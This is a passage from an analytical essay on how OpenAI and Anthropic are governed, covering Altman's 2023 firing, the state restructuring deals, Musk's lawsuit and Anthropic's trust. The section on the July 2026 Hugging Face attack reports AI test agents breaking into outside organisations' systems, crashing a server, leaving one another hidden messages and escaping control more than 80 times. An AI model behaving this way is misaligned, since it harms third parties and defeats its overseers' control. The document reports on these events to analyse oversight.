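The cap did little to reduce everyday commercial pressure, because an investor far below the limit still wanted the company to grow as fast as it could. The founders were thinking of a more remote possibility, that a company with AGI might collect a large share of the world's wealth. They later weakened even this protection. The Economist reported in 2023 that the cap would rise by 20 percent a year from 2025, which would double it in about four years and multiply it by 38 in twenty.

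### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, four of the nonprofit's six directors dismissed Altman. They were Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. They said he had not been "consistently candid" with them but gave no examples.

Legally, the dismissal worked. No investor could overrule the directors or vote them out. But they could not make anyone else stay.

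Microsoft had promised OpenAI about $13 billion, much of it as computing power, and had the right to use OpenAI's existing models. It had no seat on the board and learned of Altman's dismissal only shortly before the public did. Within three days it offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to join them. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to accept, including Sutskever, who had changed his mind.

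Many of them also had shares to sell. Investors led by Thrive Capital were preparing to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, roughly three times its value early that year. A researcher whose stake had been worth $1 million at the earlier valuation could expect about $3 million for it, but probably not if Altman and most of the staff left.

The directors could therefore either give way or keep legal control of a company with almost no employees. When executives warned that the company might collapse, Toner reportedly replied that this could be consistent with the mission. She had a point, since a charity that exists to protect humanity shouldn't put a company's survival first. But few people want to work for directors who would accept the company's destruction. Altman returned after five days, and D'Angelo was the only one of the four directors to keep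 his seat.

Altman's firing was not simply a conflict between safety and profit. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed it for the new board, concluded that the directors had acted within their authority. It found that they fired Altman because they no longer trusted him, not because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Employees may also have wanted him back because they liked him and because the board would not explain its decision. Toner said in 2024 that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter and that Altman had given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. The directors might have kept more support if they had told staff this on the first day.

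However, better preparation would not have removed Microsoft's offer or the share sale. Toner and McCauley later wrote in The Economist that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives".

### The campaign to keep the charity in charge

In late 2024 OpenAI proposed ending the nonprofit's control of the business. The nonprofit would have received shares in the new company and money for charitable work.

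Twelve former employees, including Daniel Kokotajlo, William Saunders and Steven Adler, objected in a brief filed in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI in April 2025. They argued that nonprofit control was central to OpenAI's strategy and that the company had used it to recruit people who might otherwise have worked elsewhere. They were good witnesses because they worked at OpenAI when managers gave assurances about nonprofit control.

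They also worried about the OpenAI Charter, a 2018 statement of principles. OpenAI promises in it that if another careful project comes close to building AGI first, it will stop competing with that project and help it instead. Directors of an ordinary company would find it very hard to justify this to shareholders, whereas a charity's directors could at least defend it as part of their job.

Later that month, some of the same people signed "Not For Private Gain", an open letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Other signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research underlies modern AI, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The letter argued that the purpose of OpenAI's nonprofit was to see that AGI went well, not to raise money for other causes. If the nonprofit sold its control of the company, even for a fair price, it might do a lot of good by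 giving the proceeds to hospitals, but it would no longer have the power to stop a dangerous model.

EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 California nonprofits, wanted almost the opposite remedy. According to San Jose Inside's *OpenAI Cuts Sweetheart Deal with CA Attorney General*, it asked for OpenAI's charitable assets to go to an independent organisation, as happened when the insurer Blue Cross of California became a for-profit company in the 1990s. An independent charity would have no reason to protect OpenAI's managers, but it could not halt a release.

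In June 2025, two watchdog groups, the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, published the OpenAI Files, a collection of evidence about OpenAI's leadership, its culture and its directors' outside business interests. Most of the evidence was already public, so the collection is more useful as an index than as new testimony.

By then OpenAI had changed its plan, announcing in May that the nonprofit would keep control. *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025) attributes the change to "engagement and prompting" by attorneys general Kathy Jennings of Delaware and Rob Bonta of California. The former employees got the outcome they wanted on control, but OpenAI still removed the profit cap.

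### OpenAI's case for ordinary shares

OpenAI argued that investors would not supply the money it needed unless they could buy conventional shares. Robert Bartlett, who teaches law and business at Stanford, said in CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) that the nonprofit form had made it difficult to raise capital and pay employees in equity. Contracts from the time support his account. Investors in the 2024 funding round could ask for their money back if OpenAI did not convert within two years. SoftBank could cut its contribution to the next round, reducing the total from $40 billion to as little as $20 billion, if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of 2025.

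These terms show that investors wanted the change, but not that all of them would have refused to invest without it, since investors tend to ask for whatever a company has hinted it might give them. Microsoft had invested billions under the cap. Even a cap of ten times the investment would hardly have mattered to someone buying shares in March 2026, when investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion, because the company would have had to be worth more than $8 trillion before the cap applied. The unfamiliar legal form and the difficulty of listing such a company on a stock market were probably bigger obstacles than the cap. Still, it's hard to imagine OpenAI raising $122 billion in one round with the old structure.

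The company also argued that a richer charity could do more good. In a letter to Bonta defending the restructuring, OpenAI (2025) described using its research to "help confront structural inequities" and spread the technology's benefits. When OpenAI removed its profit cap, the OpenAI Foundation received its 26 percent stake, then worth about $130 billion.

Whether the charity gained from this exchange depends on how successful OpenAI becomes. The table uses an invented figure of $1 trillion for the combined amount that investors and staff could have collected under the old caps before the nonprofit received anything. It leaves out later share sales.

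| Total profits for the owners | Nonprofit's share under the cap | Nonprofit's share at 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | Nothing | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | Nothing | $260 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | $350 billion | $351 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

The Foundation does better under the new arrangement unless OpenAI becomes extraordinarily rich, in which case the Foundation does much worse. OpenAI softened this by giving the Foundation a right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. But the founders designed the cap for the case where OpenAI becomes extraordinarily rich, and OpenAI says it is trying to build a technology that could make that case realistic.

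The Foundation has been slow to spend its new wealth. In March 2026 it promised to invest at least $1 billion over the following year in areas including medical research, communities and AI safety, according to CNA's *OpenAI's nonprofit arm names leaders, plans to spend at least $1 billion*. *Not For Private Gain* (2026), an update to the 2025 letter, notes that this was less than 1 percent of a stake worth nearly $200 billion. US law requires private foundations to pay out about 5 percent a year. OpenAI's foundation isn't in that category, but the same rate would require it to pay out close to $10 billion.

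Altman said in August that he expected to have a system he would call AGI inside the company by the end of the year. If he believes that, the Foundation has little reason to wait, even though a new charity needs time to hire people and its shares are hard to sell before a stock-market listing.

### What OpenAI agreed with the two states

OpenAI needed the attorneys general of Delaware and California not to take it to court. In Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, and the Delaware Department of Justice notes that OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity". California's attorney general supervises charities that hold assets in the state. MLex (2025) reported that both had already warned the board in September 2025, after the deaths of several young people who had used ChatGPT, that OpenAI's charitable mission required safe deployment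 and that they would enforce this.

On 28 October, Jennings issued a formal statement that she did not object to the restructuring. Bonta told Fortune (2025) that he would "not be in court opposing" it. A day earlier, OpenAI had signed the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which contains the terms of the California deal. The table lists the main terms from both states' documents.

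| Subject | What OpenAI agreed | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Company directors | The Foundation alone appoints them and has the power to remove them | This lasts while it holds special "Class N" shares, which its board may give up |
| Safety decisions | Company directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' money | Neither document gives a full definition of a safety decision |
| Releases | The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt one even if the model passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds | The terms mention halting releases but not halting training |
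| Committee chair | The chair may not be a company director but may attend all its board meetings and must receive the same information | The chair has no vote there |
| Changes to the company | The Foundation must approve a new mission, a sale of major assets or new shares that can elect directors | Most Foundation directors also sit on the company's board |
| Help for the charity | The company must supply staff and technology it reasonably needs, free; if they disagree, the Foundation decides | The contract is not public |
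| Public reporting | The company must report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year | The terms set no detailed contents |
| Notice to California | The Foundation must give 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or mission, or to weaker Class N rights | Bonta gets time to object, not a veto |

The most unusual term is the duty to consider only the mission. Directors of a public benefit corporation can normally weigh a safety measure against its cost to shareholders. But if OpenAI's directors were deciding whether to delay a model for eight weeks, they would have to ignore about $0.8 billion in lost sales.

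It would be very hard to catch a director who broke this rule. Her duty to the mission would bar her from citing profit as a reason, but she could still say that the model was safe enough. She could also say that the mission would suffer if a less careful competitor took the lead, much as Shaya Zarkesh's colleagues reasoned at Anthropic.

The Safety and Security Committee's powers are more practical. Altman was one of the committee's leaders when OpenAI (2024) set it up, so he was helping to oversee his own decisions. He left the committee that September, and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, now chairs it. The California agreement also requires the company to sign a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over safety matters, and to send Bonta the contract, which the public has not seen.

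OpenAI gave the Foundation "sole" power to appoint the company's directors, but the California agreement does not use that word for the power to remove them. The agreement therefore doesn't rule out shareholders also having some power of removal, which could matter in another crisis.

Weissman, a critic of the restructuring, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. That is too strong, since by their own account the directors tried to do so in 2023. But the way they failed supports his wider point. Adler told CalMatters that the safety committee needed more independence to work well. Not For Private Gain welcomed the mission-only duty, but its organisers still considered the overall restructuring a major loss for the public.

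### Musk v. Altman

Elon Musk sued to undo much of this. He had put $38 million into OpenAI in its early years, and claimed that Altman and Brockman "stole a charity" by using his support for an altruistic project to build a business that would make them rich. He asked for the removal of both men and more than $100 billion in damages, which would have gone to OpenAI's nonprofit rather than to him, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit, sides with OpenAI in bitter feud*.

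OpenAI replied that Musk wanted to help his own AI company, xAI. His motives made him an awkward advocate for a charity, though they would not make his claims false. Mathew (2025) reported in *California attorney general declines to join Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI* that California had refused to join him in April 2025 because it did not see how his lawsuit served the public interest.

The case produced some of the best evidence about how the nonprofit worked, because witnesses had to answer under oath. In a deposition before the trial, Sutskever said he had written the independent directors a 52-page memo in 2023, in which he accused Altman of a consistent pattern of lying and setting his executives against each other. Much of the supporting material came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. Sutskever's testimony explains why the directors lost trust in Altman, but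 he was on one side of the dispute and some of his account was second-hand.

At the trial, Kolter testified that his committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model. On many other occasions, its requests for more information before its final review had also caused delays. He said nobody had resisted. Not For Private Gain, which quotes the transcript, called this encouraging but noted that the public does not know which models he meant or what worried the committee.

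Bret Taylor, who chairs both the Foundation and the company, was less reassuring when a lawyer asked whether the nonprofit had its own safety researchers. He described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization" and said that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". The Foundation doesn't need its own researchers to supervise the company's safety work, but Taylor didn't mention this supervisory role, which the attorneys general had fought to preserve.

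The trial began in Oakland, California, on 27 April 2026. On 18 May the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had waited too long to sue. The jury was advisory, so the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, could have rejected its finding, but she adopted it and dismissed his claims.

A legal deadline of this kind usually runs from when a person knew, or should have known, about the harm. Musk had discussed a for-profit arm with his co-founders by 2018 and first sued in 2024. Because he was late, the court did not decide whether Altman and Brockman had betrayed the charity, so OpenAI won the case without being cleared. Musk's lawyer announced an appeal. If it succeeds, it will probably lead to further argument in court about the original claims, not an immediate victory for Musk.

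The result also shows how few people can defend a charity's purpose. A donor may sue too late or have business interests of his own, and members of the public usually can't sue, which leaves the attorneys general to do it.

### The response to the attack on Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack was the first serious test of the new arrangements. The committee's power to halt releases was of little use because the attack happened during testing. Its authority also covers how the company develops models and lets it demand safeguards, so it could have acted earlier, but only if someone had told it about the danger.

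*Not For Private Gain* used OpenAI's disclosures to list several occasions when someone might have done so. A team noticed as early as May that supposedly separate agents were leaving each other messages. On 27 June, staff linked suspicious activity to the hacking test but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI restarted the tests three days later. It is not known whether the committee heard about any of this.

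After the attack, OpenAI said the committee would oversee its investigation. In September, TechCrunch reported that Kolter had not commented publicly on the incidents, according to a Ukrainian version published by InternetUA. It is also unclear whether the committee had any part in shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. Its two formal delays before May are therefore the best evidence that it uses its powers. There is no public evidence that it issued an order after July.

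That September the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the committee. Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback at OpenAI, left in 2021 and later worked on AI safety for the US government. His *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over three years. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to make that risk acceptable.

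A company that wanted a compliant committee would have been unlikely to choose him. But he is only one member, and he asked the world to judge OpenAI by "externally verifiable behavior and results". Outsiders cannot verify decisions the committee makes in private.

California responded more forcefully. Bonta opened a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena around the start of October. California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) described the subpoena as part of a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents at the company. Bonta sued on 16 November and called the attack "the predictable result of an internal culture at OpenAI that prioritizes growth", according to Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The allegation, on which no court has ruled, is close to what Jan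 Leike and David Robinson had said.

California argues that OpenAI broke the state's unfair competition law by misleading people about the safety of its testing and letting agents enter other organisations' systems, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). It also argues that unsafe testing is a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that harms a community or a large number of people. Bonta cites 80 known incidents. OpenAI had reported losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but these were not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

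OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the state seemed to single out the company for a problem every major lab had identified (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). He said OpenAI had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. He has a point about the other labs, since Anthropic's models had also broken into outside systems, but the scale of OpenAI's attack gives the state a reason to start with OpenAI.

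The civil penalties alone would matter little to OpenAI. California wants $2,500 per violation from each defendant, and it has named both the Foundation and the company. If a court counted 80 violations by each, the total would be $400,000, which OpenAI earned in about five minutes in the third quarter, though the court might count many more. The state is also asking for any profits OpenAI made through the alleged misconduct and for an order to change its practices, which could restrict testing more than a small fine would.

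California could have brought both claims against a company that no charity controls. The lawsuit therefore shows that a state can act against a lab, but it is only weak evidence that OpenAI's nonprofit status made it easier to do so. Because the Foundation is a defendant, the charity might have to pay part of the penalty for failing to restrain its own company.

Delaware appears to have taken no public action over the incidents. Fifteen other states wrote to OpenAI after the attack, demanding that it preserve its records and stop the tests until it could show they were safe. The Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* lists the signatories, and neither Delaware nor California is among them. Jennings may be asking questions privately, as her agreement with OpenAI allows.

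### Who would have to say no

The Foundation has the legal power to stop OpenAI's managers, but most of its directors also sit on the company's board. When Not For Private Gain checked in September, the Foundation had ten directors, and all except Kolter sat on both boards. Christiano's addition makes eleven, two of whom serve only the charity. OpenAI says it arranged the boards this way "to avoid fragmented governance" and to help the mission and commercial success advance together. A single group can decide faster and will know more about the business than outsiders would, but when the company needs the Foundation's approval, the nine shared directors are largely ruling on their own requests.

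OpenAI promised Delaware and California that, within a year, its nonprofit would have a second director who was not on the company's board. Christiano's appointment satisfies Delaware, which asked for two such directors, including the committee's chair. California asked for "at least one current" director besides the chair, and Christiano was not a director when OpenAI signed. On a strict reading, one of the existing nine had to leave the company's board by late October 2026. Adding an outside expert probably does more for safety than that would have done, so Bonta may not object.

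Business ties make the overlap worse. Not For Private Gain found that six of the ten had commercial links to OpenAI or its market. Taylor runs a company that builds chatbots with OpenAI's models, and two directors who joined in July run banks that are OpenAI customers. Under the agreement, a majority of the company's directors must be independent, but the company's board decides whether a relationship compromises a director's independence. Such ties give a director something to lose, but they don't decide how a person votes. D'Angelo also ran a business that relied on OpenAI's models in 2023, and he voted to dismiss Altman.

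Lack of information may be a bigger problem than loyalty. The committee's members work part-time, and campaigners found no public sign that the Foundation employs anyone to help the committee supervise the company. Kolter can attend every meeting of the company's board, but he won't hear about an engineer's warning there if it never reaches the board. The Foundation could address this without anyone's permission, because the agreement lets it demand staff and decide for itself how many it reasonably needs.

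Bonta has also had trouble getting information. Senior people at OpenAI agreed to be available to meet his office every quarter, and the company said in October that it would provide information. But by November he was complaining that it had not answered detailed questions about its incidents.

Not For Private Gain, written by committed critics of OpenAI, assessed 20 of the company's commitments. It identified no definite breach, but found only five that the company was clearly keeping. It presumed that OpenAI was keeping eight more, mostly because nothing suggested otherwise. It listed three as possible breaches: the mission-only duty, the supply of staff to the charity and the independence of directors. The remaining four were partly met, uncertain or not yet due.

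The charity also has a financial interest in OpenAI's value. If the Foundation's stake is worth $190 billion, a 10 percent fall in that value would cost it $19 billion, or 19 times what it planned to spend in a year. Even a director who cares only about curing diseases would have a reason to avoid frightening investors.

California also has an interest in the company's success. About half of the $366 billion in AI-related venture capital the state attracted in 2026 was linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the Los Angeles Times, and it helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus. OpenAI also promised in the 2025 agreement to keep its headquarters in California. Bonta sued despite this interest.

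The pressures that defeated the board in 2023 have mostly grown. Employees own ordinary shares, the company has promised about $750 billion for computing, and suddenly dismissing Altman would threaten its listing. The Foundation would probably find it harder to replace him now than it did then. Delaying a single model is a much smaller step. Staff don't have to choose between their employer and their savings, and if Kolter is right, managers have accepted such delays without resisting. The Foundation can probably impose modest caution this way, provided it hears about a problem in time, but nothing so far suggests that it could halt the company's main work for a year.

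OpenAI's planned listing in 2027 will show whether it intends to keep even this much nonprofit control. The EyesOnOpenAI coalition has asked Bonta to revisit his agreement before the listing, according to Economic Security Project. If OpenAI wants to weaken the Class N shares to please new investors, the Foundation must consent and give California 21 days' notice, during which Bonta could decide whether to go to court.

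## Public benefit corporations and Anthropic's trust

To protect its mission, Anthropic relies on its directors' duties under the law of public benefit corporations (PBCs) and on the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose those directors. The attorneys general of California and Delaware supervise OpenAI's mission, but none supervises Anthropic's because it has no charity above it.

### What Delaware law asks of directors

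OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations under Delaware law. Section 365 of the state's General Corporation Law requires their directors to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and the company's stated public benefit, but it does not specify how much weight each should get.

Suppose Anthropic's testers ask for eight more weeks with a new model, and the delay would cost about $1.1 billion in sales. The directors may agree because the model could hurt people, or they may release it on time because they think it will help its users and the remaining danger is small. Section 365 protects either choice, even if it doesn't strike the best balance, as long as the directors are informed, have no conflict of interest, and don't choose something that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve".

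Few directors would fail this test. Owning shares doesn't by itself give a director a conflict of interest over the balance, so Dario Amodei could vote on the delay even though Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists 245 million shares for him, which were worth about $20 billion at the offer price. Unless the charter provides otherwise, a failure to balance also doesn't count as bad faith, so directors usually don't have to pay damages.

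The directors also owe the public no duty based on the company's stated public benefit. Someone injured by a model might sue Anthropic under other laws, but couldn't sue its directors for failing to pursue that benefit.

Directors of ordinary companies already have much of this freedom. Judges rarely second-guess business decisions, and a careful board can usually argue that an accident would cost shareholders more than a delay. PBC status matters more when someone offers to buy the whole company, because directors of an ordinary Delaware company who agree to a cash sale must generally seek the best price.

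Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, discussed Twitter's sale in an Associated Press story that La Nación carried as *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*. He argued that Elon Musk's offer was so high that Twitter's directors would have breached their duties by refusing it, even if they had thought him the wrong person to run a public forum. The directors of a public benefit corporation could have considered what the buyer would do with the company. Anthropic's directors, for example, could refuse to sell Claude to someone careless. For everyday decisions about launches, the law mostly permits directors to be cautious but doesn't require it.

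Section 366 also requires a PBC to give its stockholders a statement, at least every two years, on how it has promoted its public benefit, including the standards it used to measure progress. The directors choose those standards, and Delaware requires no outside check. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that the real test will come when the public benefit "becomes costly".

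### Who can sue over the balance

Under section 367, shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing requirement only if they together own at least 2 percent of the company's shares. If the shares trade on a national stock exchange, the threshold is 2 percent or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less.

| Company | Value | 2 percent of the shares | Minimum once listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $852 billion, in March 2026 | About $17 billion | $2 million |
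| Anthropic | $1.1 trillion, at the offer price | About $22 billion | $2 million |

The Anthropic figure comes from The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) and counts only existing shares. If Anthropic had reached that value without listing, even Amodei's $20 billion would have been too little to bring a case. Now anyone with about 24,100 shares, valued at the offer price, can bring one, as can 200 people who hold $10,000 each and sue together. At OpenAI, only Microsoft, the Foundation and a few other very large investors could qualify today. A listing at $852 billion would make the minimum holding about 8,500 times smaller.

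Staff could use this right too. Anthropic's 5,300 employees hold an estimated $232 billion in equity, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), or about $44 million each on average. The estimate may include the founders' stakes, and some junior staff have far less than the average. Still, an employee with $2 million in vested shares could sue alone, even after resigning if she kept the shares.

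She would probably lose, because the directors would only need to show that they had made an informed and defensible choice. Delaware's courts do not appear to have found any director in breach of the balancing duty. But if a judge let her case proceed, she could demand internal records, such as those showing what the directors knew about a model before they approved it.

A hedge fund can use the same section to argue that the directors gave too little weight to shareholders' interests. It would have more money for lawyers than a former researcher, and a clearer loss to claim. The lower threshold therefore exposes the directors to more lawsuits without making them more or less cautious.

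### How easily a company can leave

Elon Musk set up xAI in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation. CNBC reported in August 2025, citing state records, that the company had given up that status by 9 May 2024. Musk was suing OpenAI at the time for abandoning its charitable purpose. xAI had not announced the change, and outsiders apparently took more than a year to notice. A founder who holds most of the votes can drop a benefit corporation's duties about as easily as he adopted them.

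Delaware used to require approval from two-thirds of the voting stock before a company could give up its public benefit status, but it removed that rule in 2020. The change now needs only the ordinary procedure for amending a charter, in which the directors propose an amendment and holders of a majority of the votes approve it. Anthropic's founders could supply that majority themselves, but the board would first have to propose the amendment, and directors chosen by the trust could refuse. At OpenAI, the Foundation would have to approve a new mission.

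### Whether benefit corporations behave differently

Researchers have little evidence about large benefit corporations because there are few of them. The publicly traded ones include the eyewear company Warby Parker, the insurer Lemonade and the software company Veeva Systems, which are all far smaller than Anthropic.

In 2015, J. Haskell Murray, a law professor, checked whether early benefit corporations in several states had published the reports required by state law, and found that fewer than one in ten had. Those companies were mostly small, whereas Anthropic has plenty of lawyers to keep track of its legal duties, but the low figure suggests that nobody was enforcing the requirement.

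More than 30 US states have laws that let the directors of ordinary companies consider employees, customers and communities when they sell a business. *For Whom Corporate Leaders Bargain* (2021), by Lucian Bebchuk, Kobi Kastiel and Roberto Tallarita, examined more than 100 private-equity takeovers under such laws. Directors had negotiated higher prices for shareholders and often benefits for executives, but they had rarely obtained any protection for employees, customers or communities.

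PBC law is stronger than the older laws because it requires directors to balance competing interests, rather than merely allowing them to. But the incentives stay much the same, because shareholders still elect the directors of a typical PBC and the other people the company affects have no vote. Anthropic's founders tried to address this by letting someone other than shareholders choose part of the board.

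### How the trust chooses directors

The trust holds a single special share, Class T, with no right to dividends or sale proceeds. The trustees can't sell the share, and Anthropic can't dilute its power by issuing more. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the original design, in which the trustees would choose one of five directors at first, then two, then three, as time passed or Anthropic raised more money.

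Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes a body of five trustees with backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. They serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. They also get advance notice of some major actions. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous loops (2026), gives two examples from the charter, transferring a sufficiently capable model and transferring a majority of the shares. Notice gives the trustees time to talk to the directors they chose, or to replace them, but it doesn't let them veto the action.

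Anthropic's board now has seven seats, and the trust's majority is less secure than the usual "four out of seven" description suggests. An Associated Press story, summarised in Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, explains why.

| Seats | Who fills them |
|---|---|
| Three | The trust alone |
| One | The trust nominates someone, but the board's nominating committee must consent |
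| Three | Shareholders, with 50.1 percent of the vote in the founders' hands |

The founders will probably control the nominating committee. Nasdaq normally wants independent directors to choose nominees, but it exempts a "controlled company", where one holder can elect most of the board. Anthropic qualifies because of the trust's share. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), the company is using the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee. The trust's power over the board is therefore the legal reason a founder may help decide whom it can appoint.

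If the trust's three directors voted to hold back a model and the shareholders' three voted to release it, the seventh director would decide. The trust cannot remove that director without the committee's consent. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes that the trust has no direct power to dismiss Dario Amodei. Its directors could vote to replace him, but they would need a fourth vote from a director the founders' side had accepted.

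The seventh seat might also stay empty. When loops examined the charter in early October 2026, one of the four board seats the trust fills had been vacant since Jay Kreps resigned in May. The trust had therefore chosen only three of the six sitting directors, and the chief executive could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. This left the trust without a working majority during the summer, when Anthropic's models broke into outside organisations.

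### The case for the trust

Anthropic's trustees gain nothing if the company launches a model on time, so they can judge whether a delay is wise without considering what it would cost their own institution. The OpenAI Foundation has much wider powers than the trust, but its charitable budget depends on OpenAI's share price. The trustees are also separate from Anthropic's board, while most of the Foundation's directors sit on OpenAI's.

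The trustees choose directors who can read the accounts, question engineers and work with the managers every month, so they don't have to be able to run an AI company themselves. The Standard reports that two of those directors, the Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan and the former White House official Chris Liddell, make up the board's safety and risk committee. Directors who know that the trust can replace them have less reason to fear disappointed shareholders.

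Research on Danish companies gives some support to the idea that this design helps a company think long term. Charitable foundations control several large Danish firms, including Novo Nordisk and Carlsberg. Steen Thomsen and colleagues found in 2018 that such firms replaced their managers less often, borrowed less and survived longer than comparable companies. But a Danish foundation usually has enough votes to choose all the directors that shareholders elect, and a company that survives longer isn't necessarily more cautious.

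### The case against it

Critics have complained for years that the trust was slow to use its powers. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* records a board of four in 2024: Dario and Daniela Amodei, Yasmin Razavi and Jay Kreps. Only Kreps held a seat that belonged to the trust. Two of the original five trustees, including Paul Christiano, had already left, and the others had not yet replaced them. Christiano now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board.

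The trust had filled some of the gaps by 2026. Anthropic announced that Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, was joining Neil Buddy Shah, Richard Fontaine and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar. The company described the four as experienced in global health, national security, law, policy and economics, but did not mention AI safety, which had come first in its original list of the trustees' expertise. That supports thezvi's view that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

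Shah and his colleagues could make up for this by hiring technical advisers, but there is no public sign that the trust has its own staff. Without advisers, trustees who are not specialists would have to rely on Anthropic's researchers to point out their own mistakes. The embedded evaluators Anthropic has promised could help if they reported to the trust as well as to the company.

Another problem is that the trust's full terms do not appear to be public. The Wall Street Journal reported in October, in an article that Bilanz published in German as *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), that the trust could block important decisions under rules Anthropic had not disclosed. loops could find neither the trust agreement nor a separate voting agreement, which might oblige the trust to appoint certain directors. Without both documents, outsiders can't be sure the trustees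 are as free as they seem.

A body that guards a company's mission can lose to the people who run the business, as happened at the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it agreed to an independent board that would protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's said it would stop selling in Israeli-occupied territory. The next year Unilever sold the Israeli business to a local company that kept selling in the territory, and the board sued. Co-founder Jerry Greenfield resigned in 2025, saying the brand had lost its independence. Anthropic's trust has more power than that board had, because it elects directors of the whole company. But it too would have to stop managers who control the company's money, staff and information.

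### What the trust is known to have done

The trust has chosen directors, and its members advise Anthropic's leaders on major decisions. The trust is not publicly known to have stopped or reversed anything the managers wanted to do. At OpenAI, by contrast, the head of the safety committee has testified under oath that the committee formally requested two delays.

The trust's closest thing to a public test came in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause. The policy at the time required the board to consult the trust before changing it, so the trustees should have had a chance to object. The public doesn't know whether they agreed, objected or asked for something in return. The new policy lets the trustees refuse to approve some Risk Reports, but Anthropic has not reported any refusals.

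The trust could be effective even if its trustees never object publicly. Managers may drop an idea because they expect the trustees to dislike it, and a private warning can work better than a public fight. But outsiders couldn't distinguish such trustees from ones who never objected at all. Anthropic could help by publishing how often the trustees objected and how often the company then changed its plans, without naming the models.

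### How the founders could remove the trust

The trust's early critics worried most about investors. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust, on terms Anthropic had not made clear. The company had presented this power as a failsafe for an experiment, one that would let a large enough supermajority of stockholders correct the trust without the trustees' consent if it behaved badly.

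The trust is now mostly at risk from insiders. According to NPR, dissolving it requires the approval of all seven co-founders and a majority vote among shareholders with voting rights. Large corporate investors can do little by themselves. Google and Amazon get shares without ordinary voting rights, thezvi reports, although The Tech Portal put their stakes at more than $100 billion each.

Roberto Tallarita, who teaches at Harvard Law School and co-wrote the takeover study, described a possible dispute to NPR. In his example, the trust's directors want two more months of tests on a powerful model, but the founders disagree. The founders and employees then "basically ally against the trustee and neutralize their control rights". The trustees would know this in advance, so they might give way without a vote.

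The requirement that all seven founders agree to dissolve the trust is a real protection, because a single founder who sided with the trustees could save it. In ordinary votes, each founder has one say in how their joint share votes, so four could presumably outvote three. Seven people who left OpenAI together and have run a company for more than five years may agree more often than most groups, but they might find it harder to agree on abolishing the company's best-known safeguard.

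Employees would have mixed motives too. A 5 percent fall in the share price would cost them about $12 billion together, giving them a strong reason to dislike a long delay. But Anthropic issues staff a special class of share for voting on certain limited matters, and thezvi says those votes depend almost entirely on how much stock an employee has pledged to charity. This gives more influence to people who have already given up part of their wealth, though they might still want a high share price to benefit their charities.

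### What listing changes

Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus about most of the arrangements that critics of the profit motive would welcome. According to NDTV Profit, the company said that pursuing its public benefit could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, even at a near-term cost to shareholders. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*, which relays CNBC, reports that the company also warned that the trust and the founders may have different interests from other shareholders, and that their votes could make an unwelcome takeover harder.

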